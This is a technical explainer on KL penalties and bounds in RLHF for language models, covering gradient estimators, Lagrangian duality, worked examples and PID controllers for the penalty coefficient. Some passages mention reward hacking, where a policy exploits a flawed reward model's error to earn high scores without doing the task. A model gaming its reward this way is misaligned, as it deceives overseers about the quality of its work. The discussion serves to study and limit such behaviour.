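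Putting k3 in the reward is worse, because E[k3 · s] equals the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference. Further away, the subtracted forward-KL term pushes the policy to assign less probability to text that the reference writes.

In the earlier example, the policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the policy's only parameter is the log odds of A, the correct gradient of the KL divergence is 0.1014.

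| Estimator | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.1014 |
| k2 | 0.1014 | 0.0021 |
| k3 | 0.1000 | 0.0014 |

When the policy is close to the reference, the k3 loss is almost right because forward and reverse KL nearly agree. When the models are further apart, k2 and k3 give very different gradients. If training has raised a nonsense string's probability from one in a million under the reference to one in ten, k2 multiplies s by 11.5 for that string, while k3 multiplies it by just under 1 and can never exceed 1. If training has instead cut a response to a thousandth of its reference probability, the factors are −6.9 for k2 and −999 for k3. Liu and colleagues warn that the k3 loss is therefore weak against text the policy overproduces and can cause explosive updates on text whose probability has fallen far below the reference.

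The k3 loss also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example with β = 1, this policy writes C 48 percent of the time, against 34 percent for π*. With β = 0.1, it still writes A and B about 3 percent of the time each, while π* has all but eliminated both. A developer who switches from one term to the other without changing β is therefore training towards a different policy.

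#### Whole responses and single tokens

These derivations treat a whole response as a single choice, but most code computes a KL term for each token and adds them up. Tang and Munos show that a loss built this way gives at best part of the gradient. It leaves out each token's effect on the context for later tokens, which can lead the policy into text where it diverges much more from the reference. The correct gradient multiplies each token's s by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards, whereas a token-level k2 loss uses only that token's log-ratio.

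A penalty in the reward can avoid this problem, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that follow it. So although Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent for whole responses, the two may not be equivalent in token-level code.

Squaring the total log-ratio of the response would restore the equivalence. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 at this level for language models that do not write strictly from left to right. It rejects k3 because its exponential of the log-ratio becomes unstable for whole responses. Another option, from *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), is a combined term, "k3+", that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

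### What happened in training runs

Liu and colleagues tested placing the KL penalty in the loss, using GRPO on two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used about 7,300 problems and sampled eight new responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Every penalised run used β = 0.5. The figures are average benchmark scores.

| Run | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general reasoning |
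|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL term | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The k1 loss behaved much like having no penalty, as expected from the algebra. In the 7B run, the policy even drifted further from the reference late in training than it did with no KL term, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the added noise. The k2 loss kept the policy closer to the reference than the k3 loss did and gave steadier rewards but slightly lower benchmark scores. All the runs with a working penalty did far worse than the run without one, so β = 0.5 was probably much too strong for this task. If so, a looser penalty would look better whatever its direction.

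Liu and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. Where stability matters most, they suggest a penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities. This penalty multiplies s by π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with five fresh responses per prompt and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, including all the Llama runs except the one at β = 0.1.

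The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably, and k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6.21 percent on mathematics and 19.06 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 15.94 percent on mathematics and 3.65 percent on the science questions. Both models therefore scored higher with k1 in the reward on both sets of questions, but the advantage was not consistently larger outside the training domain.

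Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which should give the full gradient. In runs of 150 steps at β = 0.1, both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places scored best outside mathematics. Since k3 collapsed when it was in the reward alone, this is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the estimator.

The k3 loss did slightly better than the correct gradient in one study and worse in the other, but the studies used different algorithms and placements. Both also compared runs at equal β, which can produce different divergences. Tang and Munos came closer to a fair comparison by plotting reward against the KL divergence reached. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, a correct gradient and the k3 loss gave similar curves, while the k1 loss needed more divergence for the same reward. They suggest that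 the first two were similar because the policy stayed close to the reference.

The choice mattered much more in a second experiment, where the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The token-level k3 loss did little to reduce the divergence. A correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and the full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

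For a short run that stays near its reference, k3 in the loss is a workable approximation. For a long run or a weak penalty, k1 in the reward is the safer default, and Shah and colleagues recommend it. To select it in VeRL or SkyRL, the developer turns on use_kl_in_reward and chooses the k1 estimator. In OpenRLHF, the developer chooses k1 and leaves use_kl_loss off.

### When the samples are not fresh

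The gradient results assume that the current policy generated the responses. When an older policy, π_old, generated them, the gradient needs the same importance weight, w = π/π_old, as the KL estimate. PPO already applies such a ratio to the reward, so it also corrects a penalty inside the reward, subject to clipping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's separate KL term lacks the weight.

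Adding it does more than correct for old samples. The weight contains π, so it has its own derivative, w · s. Differentiating the weighted estimator gives

∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · s + w · (1 − ρ) · s = w · log(π/π_ref) · s

and the average of this over π_old's tokens is the reverse-KL gradient for the next-token distribution. The weight therefore repairs the direction of the k3 loss as well, and it does so even on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its derivative does not vanish. This works only if the code differentiates through the weight. Treating w as a fixed number corrects for the old samples but brings back the forward-KL gradient.

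*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes this correction as one of the changes that stabilized its reinforcement learning. The developers were concerned about tokens that the policy had made much less likely than the reference did, because plain k3 produces huge updates for them. Suppose both the reference and π_old give a token a probability of 0.1, and the current policy gives it 0.0001. Plain k3 multiplies s by −999, while the weighted version multiplies it by about −0.007. The developers also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

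A weight for each token still leaves out the token's effect on later text, while the exact weight for a whole response is very noisy when the response is long. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues propose converting the KL loss into the number that multiplies s, then applying PPO's ratio and clipping to that number as if it were a reward. The code should recompute the number on each pass over the batch because the policy keeps changing.

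Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct without an exact correction on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a small β of 0.005. Training was unstable with no KL term, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither gives an unbiased gradient on old samples. The same two combinations were stable when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at asynchrony level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher. A penalty can therefore stabilize asynchronous training even on tasks where it lowers scores with fresh samples.

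Zhang avoids importance weights altogether by returning to the formula for the optimum. Taking its logarithm gives an equation that holds for every response:

β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

Training can use least squares to fit the policy so that the two sides of the equation match. If the samples cover every possible response and the network can represent π*, the best fit does not depend on which policy generated the samples. Zhang's method, however, replaces π_ref with the policy that generated the data, so it limits how far the policy moves from a recent checkpoint. Limiting total drift from the SFT model as well requires a separate term.

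## How a penalty differs from an explicit bound

For a single prompt, the policy with the highest mean reward within ε nats of the reference has the same formula as π*, the optimum of the penalised problem. So in theory, for every bound that restricts the policy, some penalty coefficient gives the same optimum. But that coefficient depends on the reward, and the equivalence holds only for a fully optimised policy. Most of the practical differences between a penalty and a bound follow from these two caveats.

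### The multiplier plays the part of β

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraint into the objective and multiply it by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε] = E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λε

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ above zero, the policy that maximises L is π* with β = λ.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, carry out this calculation and show that the bounded problem has exactly one solution. The remaining step is to find the λ at which this policy's divergence equals ε. Only one value works, because differentiating the formula for π* gives

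dKL/dλ = −Var(r)/λ³

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π*. The divergence falls steadily as λ rises, unless every response earns the same reward.

Let V(ε) be the highest mean reward achievable within ε nats of the reference model. The multiplier λ is also the slope of V at ε, which is the rate at which reward increases as the bound is loosened. At a penalised optimum, this rate is therefore β per nat.

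### A worked example

Suppose the reference model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) are 0.70, 0.25 · e = 0.68 and 0.05 · e³ = 1.00. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.38, gives the probabilities in the third row.

| β or λ | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
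| Reference model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 31% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 22% | 25% | 53% | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Setting the penalty coefficient β to 1 gives a policy 0.68 nats from the reference, and setting the bound ε to 0.68 nats gives the same policy, with a Lagrange multiplier of 1. Loosening the bound from 0.68 to 1.00 nats raises the mean reward by 0.29, or about 0.92 per nat, which lies between the multipliers at the two bounds.

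If every reward doubles, to 0, 2 and 6, and β stays at 1, the exponents r/β are the same as those for the original rewards at β = 0.5. The policy therefore writes C 89 percent of the time, and the KL rises from 0.68 to 2.37. With a bound of 0.68, the policy stays the same and only the multiplier changes, from 1 to 2.

### When the two forms agree

Replacing the bound with a multiplier relies on strong duality, which holds under two conditions. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the KL-bounded problem meets both. First, the problem is convex, because mean reward is linear in the response probabilities and any mixture of two policies that satisfy the bound also satisfies it. Second, at least one policy lies strictly inside the bound (Slater's condition), since the reference does whenever ε is above zero. At ε = 0,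 the reference is the only policy allowed, and no finite λ reproduces it unless all rewards are equal.

At the solution, the multiplier and the bound satisfy

λ · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε] = 0

Under this condition, called complementary slackness, either the policy's divergence equals the bound, or λ is zero and the bound has no effect. In the example, always writing C earns the highest possible reward at a divergence of −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats, so a bound of 5 nats would give the same solution as maximising the reward alone. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, prove the same boundary cases for a related constraint, which limits how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers can differ from a target mix.

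When a reward only marks answers as right or wrong, even a fairly small bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20 percent of the time. A policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, is always right and has a divergence of log 5 = 1.61 nats. A policy that always writes one particular correct answer is also always right, and its divergence is 4.6 nats if the reference writes that answer 1 percent of the time. A bound of 5 nats allows both policies and favours neither, whereas even a tiny penalty favours the first. A slack bound and a weak penalty can therefore lead to very different amounts of variety in the answers.

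Going from a penalty to a bound is easier. A policy that maximises the penalised objective also earns the most reward possible within its own KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose that divergence is K nats. If another policy earned more reward within K nats, it would also score higher on the penalised objective, which contradicts the first policy being the maximiser. *Advanced Policies* (2020) gives this argument, which does not need convexity.

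Finding a penalty coefficient β that matches a given bound does require convexity, which neural networks do not provide. The problem is convex in the response probabilities, but training adjusts a network's parameters, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the objective is no longer concave in those. Some bounds may therefore have no matching coefficient. For example, if a network could represent only three policies, with divergences of 0, 1 and 2 nats and mean rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, a bound of 1 nat would select the middle policy. No penalty would select it, because β would have to be below 0.4 for it to beat the first policy and above 0.6 for it to beat the third.

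A weaker relationship survives. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies a network can represent at coefficients β₁ and β₂, with β₂ the larger. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own coefficient. Adding those two inequalities gives

(β₂ − β₁) · (KL₁ − KL₂) ≥ 0

so raising β never increases the divergence of the optimum, though the divergence may jump over some values.

### Converting between β and ε

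The conversion has a simple formula when rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose that, for one prompt, the rewards of the reference's responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²). Multiplying it by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives, up to a constant,

exp(−(r − μ − σ²/β)² / 2σ²)

The rewards under π* are therefore also normal, with the same spread and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. The KL between two normal distributions of equal spread is the squared gap between their means divided by 2σ²:

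KL = (σ²/β)² / 2σ² = σ²/(2β²)

This is the divergence between the two policies as well as between their rewards, because the log-ratio of π* to π_ref depends on a response only through its reward. Solving for β, and substituting the result into the gain of σ²/β, gives

β = σ / √(2 · KL)

gain in mean reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 1, a bound of 2 nats corresponds to β = 0.5 and a gain of 2. A bound of 8 nats corresponds to β = 0.25 and a gain of 4, so halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

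The square root appears because KL has its minimum at the reference. A small tilt towards better responses raises the mean reward in proportion to the size of the tilt but raises the KL only in proportion to the square of that size, so the first nats add the most reward. For the same reason, KL = σ²/(2β²) is a good approximation for almost any reward distribution when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. In the three-response example, σ is 0.73. At β = 10 the formula gives 0.0027 nats, and the true figure is 0.0030. At β = 1 it gives 0.27, far below the true 0.68, because the reward distribution is skewed by C, which is rare and much better than the other responses.

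Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy at a given KL can gain more than σ√(2·KL), whatever algorithm produced it. Here σ describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation of 0.73 for the policy at 0.68 nats would give a maximum gain of 0.86, but the actual gain is 1.15. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL.

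Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact expression for the optimal policy. The log-ratio of π* to π_ref is r/β − log Z. Its average over π* is the reverse KL, and its average over π_ref is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and leaves

gain in mean reward = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.47 nats, which add up to the gain of 1.15. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the expression reduces to the square-root formula.

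A developer can also estimate which KL bound matches a penalty coefficient β without assuming any particular distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sample responses from the reference model, score them and weight each by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The estimated KL is the weighted mean reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight. Repeating the calculation for a range of β gives a table of coefficients and matching bounds before any training. In their tests on summarisation and safety prompts, about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, although estimates converged more slowly at small β.

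The method's estimate from n samples can never exceed log n, which matters at large divergences. With 10,000 responses the limit is 9.2 nats, so the method could not represent a policy at 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when they reweighted samples to estimate the optimal reward in their sentiment task, and they gave no estimate for the largest divergences.

The Gaussian formula can give implausible results when the coefficient is small. For the coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used with rewards of variance one, it predicts divergences of 50 and 556 nats, with mean rewards 10 and 33 standard deviations above the reference model's. A real reward model is unlikely to give scores that high. The variance of one also included differences between prompts, so the formula's σ, the spread among responses to a single prompt, would have been smaller.

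### Where the equivalence breaks down in training

The equivalence describes the best possible policies, and trained policies usually fall short of them. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the estimated optimum on their sentiment task, using a 124-million-parameter model. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was well below the optimum at the same KL, though more training closed most of the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found larger shortfalls with PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation when they tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise and a 7-billion-parameter model to respond safely. Even the best runs from a broad search over settings were far below the optimum at every divergence tested. Drawing many responses from the reference and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the optimum, so it is attainable.

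A penalty also takes effect as soon as the policy diverges from the reference model, while a bound of 10 nats has no effect until the divergence reaches 10 nats. Until then, a bounded run optimizes the reward alone, and it may use up much of the 10 nats on changes that barely raise the reward. A penalized run and a bounded run can therefore follow different paths and stop at different policies, even if the coefficient and bound match in theory.

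#### Equal coefficients, different distances

Ziegler and colleagues reported that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during the run to reach a chosen KL divergence.

This is partly because the objective is fairly flat near the optimum, so a run can have almost the best possible score at a wide range of divergences. In the three-response example at β = 1, the best value of the penalised objective is 0.87, and the reference's value is 0.40. A policy at 0.39 nats can reach 0.84, and one at almost three times that divergence, 1.14 nats, can reach 0.82.

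Fixing the divergence removes most of this ambiguity. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the bound and its mean reward is within δ of the highest the bound allows, its KL from the optimal policy is at most δ/λ. At a bound of 0.68 nats, where λ is 1, a policy whose mean reward is within 0.05 of the highest is therefore within 0.05 nats of the optimal policy.

The KL can plateau under a fixed penalty even though the penalty sets no bound. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming problems. With a fixed KL penalty, the divergence levelled off early and the reward stopped rising. With no limit, the reward rose at first and then collapsed as the KL spiked. They write the penalty as a bound δ and interpret the plateau as the policy reaching the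 edge of the allowed region, but a fixed penalty contains no δ. If the penalty caused the plateau, it marks the point where further divergence no longer raised the reward by the penalty coefficient β per nat, and doubling the reward would have moved it.

#### One price for every prompt

Training runs on many prompts, and both forms usually limit the average divergence over all of them. Mroueh writes the bound this way and shows that its solution has a single λ for the whole set of prompts. An average bound, like a penalty with one β, therefore gives divergence the same weight relative to reward on every prompt, and each prompt's distance from the reference model depends on its rewards. This is easy to miss when the limit is called a "bound".

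Suppose that half the prompts have a reward spread of σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. With normally distributed rewards and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.5 nats on the first group and 8 nats on the second. A bound of 4.25 nats on the average KL divergence gives the same policy.

The alternative is to set a separate bound for each prompt. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, do this for the distance from the previous policy, so theirs is a trust region, but the mathematics carries over to a reference model. Each prompt gets its own multiplier, the λ that minimises

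λ · (ε + log E[exp(r/λ)])

where the average runs over responses from the policy that anchors the bound. The code estimates it from the responses it has already sampled for that prompt, and searching for one number takes negligible compute. With normal rewards the answer is λ = σ/√(2ε), so prompts with more varied rewards get a higher multiplier. Lee and colleagues argue that no global penalty can make this adjustment.

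Holding every prompt to the same divergence gives a smaller average reward gain than applying one penalty coefficient to all of them. In the example with two groups, a separate bound of 4.25 nats on every prompt gives gains of 1.5 and 5.8, for an average of 3.6. The penalty gives gains of 0.5 and 8, for an average of 4.25, because it allows more divergence on prompts where divergence raises reward more. The extra divergence is useful if some responses to those prompts really are much better than others. But if the rewards vary because the reward model is erratic on those prompts, the policy moves furthest where the reward is least reliable.

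*Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015)* limits the average KL divergence across states in each update. Its theory uses a limit at every state the policy could encounter, but that is impractical to enforce. In the experiments, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting every state. However, those experiments did not use language models, and the limit applied to one update at a time, so they provide little evidence about drift on individual prompts over a whole run.

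### Minimising divergence subject to a reward floor

The problem can also be turned around. A developer who knows how good the responses need to be can ask for the smallest divergence that achieves it:

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

With a multiplier ν for the floor, the Lagrangian is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ν · (E[r] − R) = −ν · [E[r] − (1/ν) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + νR

For a fixed ν above zero, minimising this is the same as maximising the penalised objective with β = 1/ν, so the solution is again π*. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, with the floor set at the reward of the usual RLHF optimum.

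In the three-response example, a reward floor of 1.55 gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 1, which is 0.68 nats from the reference. A floor of 0.40 or less changes nothing, because the reference already meets it, and no policy can meet a floor above 3. The developer can choose a point on the same curve of reward against KL by fixing the penalty coefficient β, the KL bound or the reward floor.

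A reward floor suits a task with a known standard, such as a required pass rate on automatic tests. The floor depends on the reward's scale, so if the rewards double, the floor has to double too. It also sets no limit on drift from the reference, so if the policy can reach the floor only by exploiting the reward model, the solution will include the exploit, however large the drift.

Pan and colleagues then replace the divergence with entropy and look for the most varied policy that meets the reward floor. The solution is proportional to exp(λr) and does not include π_ref, so in theory gibberish and fluent text with the same reward would be equally likely. Their trained models produced more varied text than RLHF did without losing quality. However, training started from fluent models and made a single pass over the data, so the experiments do not show that a reward floor alone would keep text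 coherent under heavier optimisation.

### What each form is good for

The strongest argument for a bound is that it does not depend on the units of the reward. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (2018)*, a reinforcement learning method that predates RLHF on large language models, replaced its penalty with a bound because the relative scale of reward and KL is arbitrary. *SPO (2024)* made the same choice and reports that a single value of the bound, ε, worked in every environment tried. The argument about units still applies to language models, but these values of ε don't show how far a language model should move from its reference, because both methods limit the step from a recent policy.

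An explicit bound on KL, measured in nats, is also easier to compare across model sizes than a penalty coefficient β. If a new reward model spreads its scores more widely than the old one, the same β has a different effect, but the same bound still allows the same KL from the reference model. Comparing models at equal KL is fair only if the prompts are the same and the responses are similar in length. Even then, a larger reference model may already give good responses more probability, in which case the same KL produces a different improvement.

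A bound is safer when the reward contains a large error. We can add a fourth response to the example, a string that the reference model writes once in a million tries and the reward model mistakenly scores at 30. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes it almost every time, at a divergence of 13.8 nats, because the extra reward far exceeds the penalty. With a bound of 0.68 nats, the multiplier rises from 1 to about 2.7, and the optimal policy writes the string about 6 percent of the time. That is still a serious fault, but the model would mostly work while a developer looked for it.

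The same insensitivity to scale is a weakness when responses differ little in reward. Dividing the example's original rewards by 100 makes the best response only 0.03 better than the worst. With a penalty of β = 1, the policy then moves only about 0.00003 nats from the reference. With a bound of 0.68 nats, it still moves the full 0.68, for a reward gain of 0.01. If differences that small are mostly noise, the bound has allowed a substantial change in the model with almost no real improvement.

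The choice between a penalty and an explicit bound depends partly on whether the size of the reward is meaningful. A reward model trained on comparisons scores responses in log odds, so a coefficient of 0.1 means that, near the optimum, another nat of KL divergence is worthwhile if it raises an even chance of winning a comparison to at least about 52.5 percent. The coefficient loses this meaning if the rewards are rescaled to a variance of one, or if they are divided by the standard deviation for each prompt, as in GRPO.

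A penalty is also simpler to run. It needs one constant and no search for a multiplier, whereas enforcing a bound requires measuring the KL throughout training and acting on measurements that may be faulty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that restricting the policy limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw, which applies to both penalties and bounds. Neither form limits the mean reward if the reward's tails are so heavy that Z is infinite for every β.

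A fixed divergence is better than a fixed β for comparing algorithms, seeds or reward models, because differences in drift from the reference model would otherwise distort the results. A fixed β is reasonable for repeated runs of one recipe with a stable reward scale, provided the developer also logs the KL and stops the run if the KL goes beyond the range of earlier runs.

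## Holding a training run to a chosen divergence

A bound or target sets the divergence in nats, but each training update still needs a penalty coefficient, β, and the right β changes as the policy learns. The usual solution is a feedback loop that measures the KL divergence on each batch, compares it with the target and adjusts β before the next batch. A cruder method is to keep β constant and stop the run when the policy has moved too far from the reference model.

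### A controller for the penalty coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues built their controller to make runs with different random seeds comparable. It has two steps:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent, from 0.100 to 0.102. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.

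With this target, the clip takes effect below 4.8 nats and above 7.2. A reading of 60 nats therefore raises β by the same 2 percent as a reading of 7.3. This stops one unusual batch from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow to respond when the policy really is moving far from the reference model. The main style experiments had about 1,950 batches, so 35 updates were less than 2 percent of a run, but they would be almost 9 percent of a run of 400 updates.

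Because the update multiplies β, doubling β takes as long from 0.01 as from 1, so the controller works on any reward scale. For the same reason, β can never become negative, and a β that starts at zero stays at zero.

The controller also lowers β when the KL is below the target. At 3 nats, β falls by 2 percent per update, which weakens the pull towards the reference until the policy moves further from it. Because the controller steers the KL towards the target from both sides, the KL will often be somewhat above it. A developer who needs a true ceiling can set the target lower or add a separate stopping rule.

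The target and the measurement must use the same unit. If the target is 6 nats per response but the code supplies a per-token average of 0.06, the policy appears far too close to the reference, so the controller lowers β by 2 percent at every update. After 350 updates, β is less than a thousandth of its starting value. A per-response target also becomes stricter as responses grow longer. If they double in length, the divergence per token must halve for the total to stay at 6 nats.

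### Dual ascent and overshoot

Dual ascent does the same job for an explicit bound by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ, which plays the part of β. Let g(λ) be the highest value of E[r] − λ · (KL − ε) that any policy can reach. The correct multiplier is the one that minimises g, and the slope of g at any λ is ε − KL, where KL is the divergence of the best policy for that λ. Stepping against the slope gives

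new λ = max(0, λ + η · (KL − ε))

where η is a small step size. (The name comes from textbooks that state the original problem as a minimisation, which turns g upside down.) In theory, the policy should be fully optimised before each step. In practice, training code alternates one policy update with one multiplier update.

Unlike β in the previous controller, λ can reach zero, as it should when the bound has no effect. However, a suitable η depends on the reward scale. With η = 0.001, an excess of 3 nats adds 0.003 to λ, which is a 3 percent change if λ is 0.1 but only 0.03 percent if λ is 10.

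The main difficulty is lag, because λ keeps rising as long as the KL is above the bound, even if the KL is already falling quickly. In a simplified run with a bound of 6 nats, suppose the correct multiplier is 0.100 and that, at this multiplier, the KL closes a tenth of its gap to 6 nats at each update. Every 0.01 of extra λ lowers the KL by a further 0.1 nats per update. If the KL starts at 9 nats and λ at 0.100, with η = 0.001, the KL returns to 6 nats after about 11 updates. By then λ has peaked at 0.117, so the KL keeps falling and reaches 5.1 nats at around update 23.

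A developer can recognise this on a chart because the coefficient peaks as the KL crosses the target, and the KL then overshoots. If η is too large, both curves oscillate, and the coefficient peaks after the KL does.

Ziegler and colleagues' controller has the same weakness, although they describe it as proportional. The error determines the change in log β, so log β accumulates past errors, just as λ does in dual ascent. While the clip is active, log β changes at a constant rate.

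### What PID control adds

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier update as a problem in control engineering. Dual ascent responds only to the accumulated error, which engineers call integral control. They added two other terms to make a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · error + K_I · sum of past errors + K_D · recent rise in KL)

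The error is KL − ε, and the three constants, called gains, set the strength of each term.

The proportional term responds to the current error and disappears when the error does. In the simplified run, adding a proportional gain of 0.01 raises λ by 0.03 immediately. The KL then returns to 6 nats after 9 updates instead of 11 and falls only to 5.6 instead of 5.1. If holding the KL at the bound requires a penalty, the proportional term can't do so alone, because it is zero there. The KL would have to settle above the bound to produce a penalty.

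The integral term supplies that lasting penalty. It keeps growing until the average error is zero, so it reaches the correct coefficient without anyone having to know it in advance. A run that starts at the reference model has a KL of zero at first, so its early errors are all negative. If the code added them up, later positive errors would have to cancel a large negative total before the controller could respond to a KL above the bound. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by never letting the sum fall below zero.

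The derivative term responds to how fast the KL is changing. Suppose the bound is 6 nats and the KL is at 4, rising by 1 nat per update. The proportional term is negative because the KL is below the bound, but the derivative term is positive and can slow the rise before the KL crosses the bound. The derivative term is also the most sensitive to noise, because the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either.

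Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on simulated robots. A language model's KL is estimated from samples and may behave differently, so the controller's gains need to be retuned.

### One target across many model sizes

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used PID control to compare Llama models trained at 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models trained at 0.6 to 32 billion. An earlier study of the same training method had kept β at 0.1, but a fixed β produces different divergences at different model sizes. They therefore wrote the problem as maximising reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ δ, with the SFT model as the reference, and had the controller steer towards a KL of 0.15.

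They chose a KL divergence of 0.15 mainly because it lies within the range in the earlier study. They also wanted a value low enough to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task well. For comparison, they cite a KL of 0.075 from the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open language model. They acknowledge that very aggressive training runs may exceed 0.15.

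The gains were 5 for the proportional term, 0.01 for the integral term and 50 for the derivative term. At a KL of 0.17, the proportional term therefore adds 0.10 to β, while the integral term adds only 0.0002 per update. To make the standard derivative term less sensitive to noise, the researchers replaced the latest change in KL with a moving average that gives each new change a weight of 1 percent, and set negative values to zero only after averaging.

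Because the gain is high, it matters whether averaging comes before or after setting falls in the KL to zero. If the KL alternately rises and falls by 0.01, the true trend is zero. Setting the falls to zero before averaging would leave an apparent rise of 0.005 per update, and a gain of 50 would then add 0.25 to β. Averaging first makes the rises and falls nearly cancel.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept β at or above 0.05 so that a temporary dip in KL could not remove the penalty. They report that the KL stayed close to 0.15 without oscillating, even though each batch of responses came from the policy of one update earlier.

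The coefficients needed to achieve this varied. In five runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed in the labels used to train the reward model, each run's median β was between 0.09 and 0.20. In all five, β fell to its minimum of 0.05 at some point. Its highest value was between 0.25 and 0.47 in four runs and 7.76 in the fifth. That spike must have been brief, because the run's median was 0.13 and its mean 0.23. With a proportional gain of 5, a single KL reading about 1.5 nats above the target could cause it.

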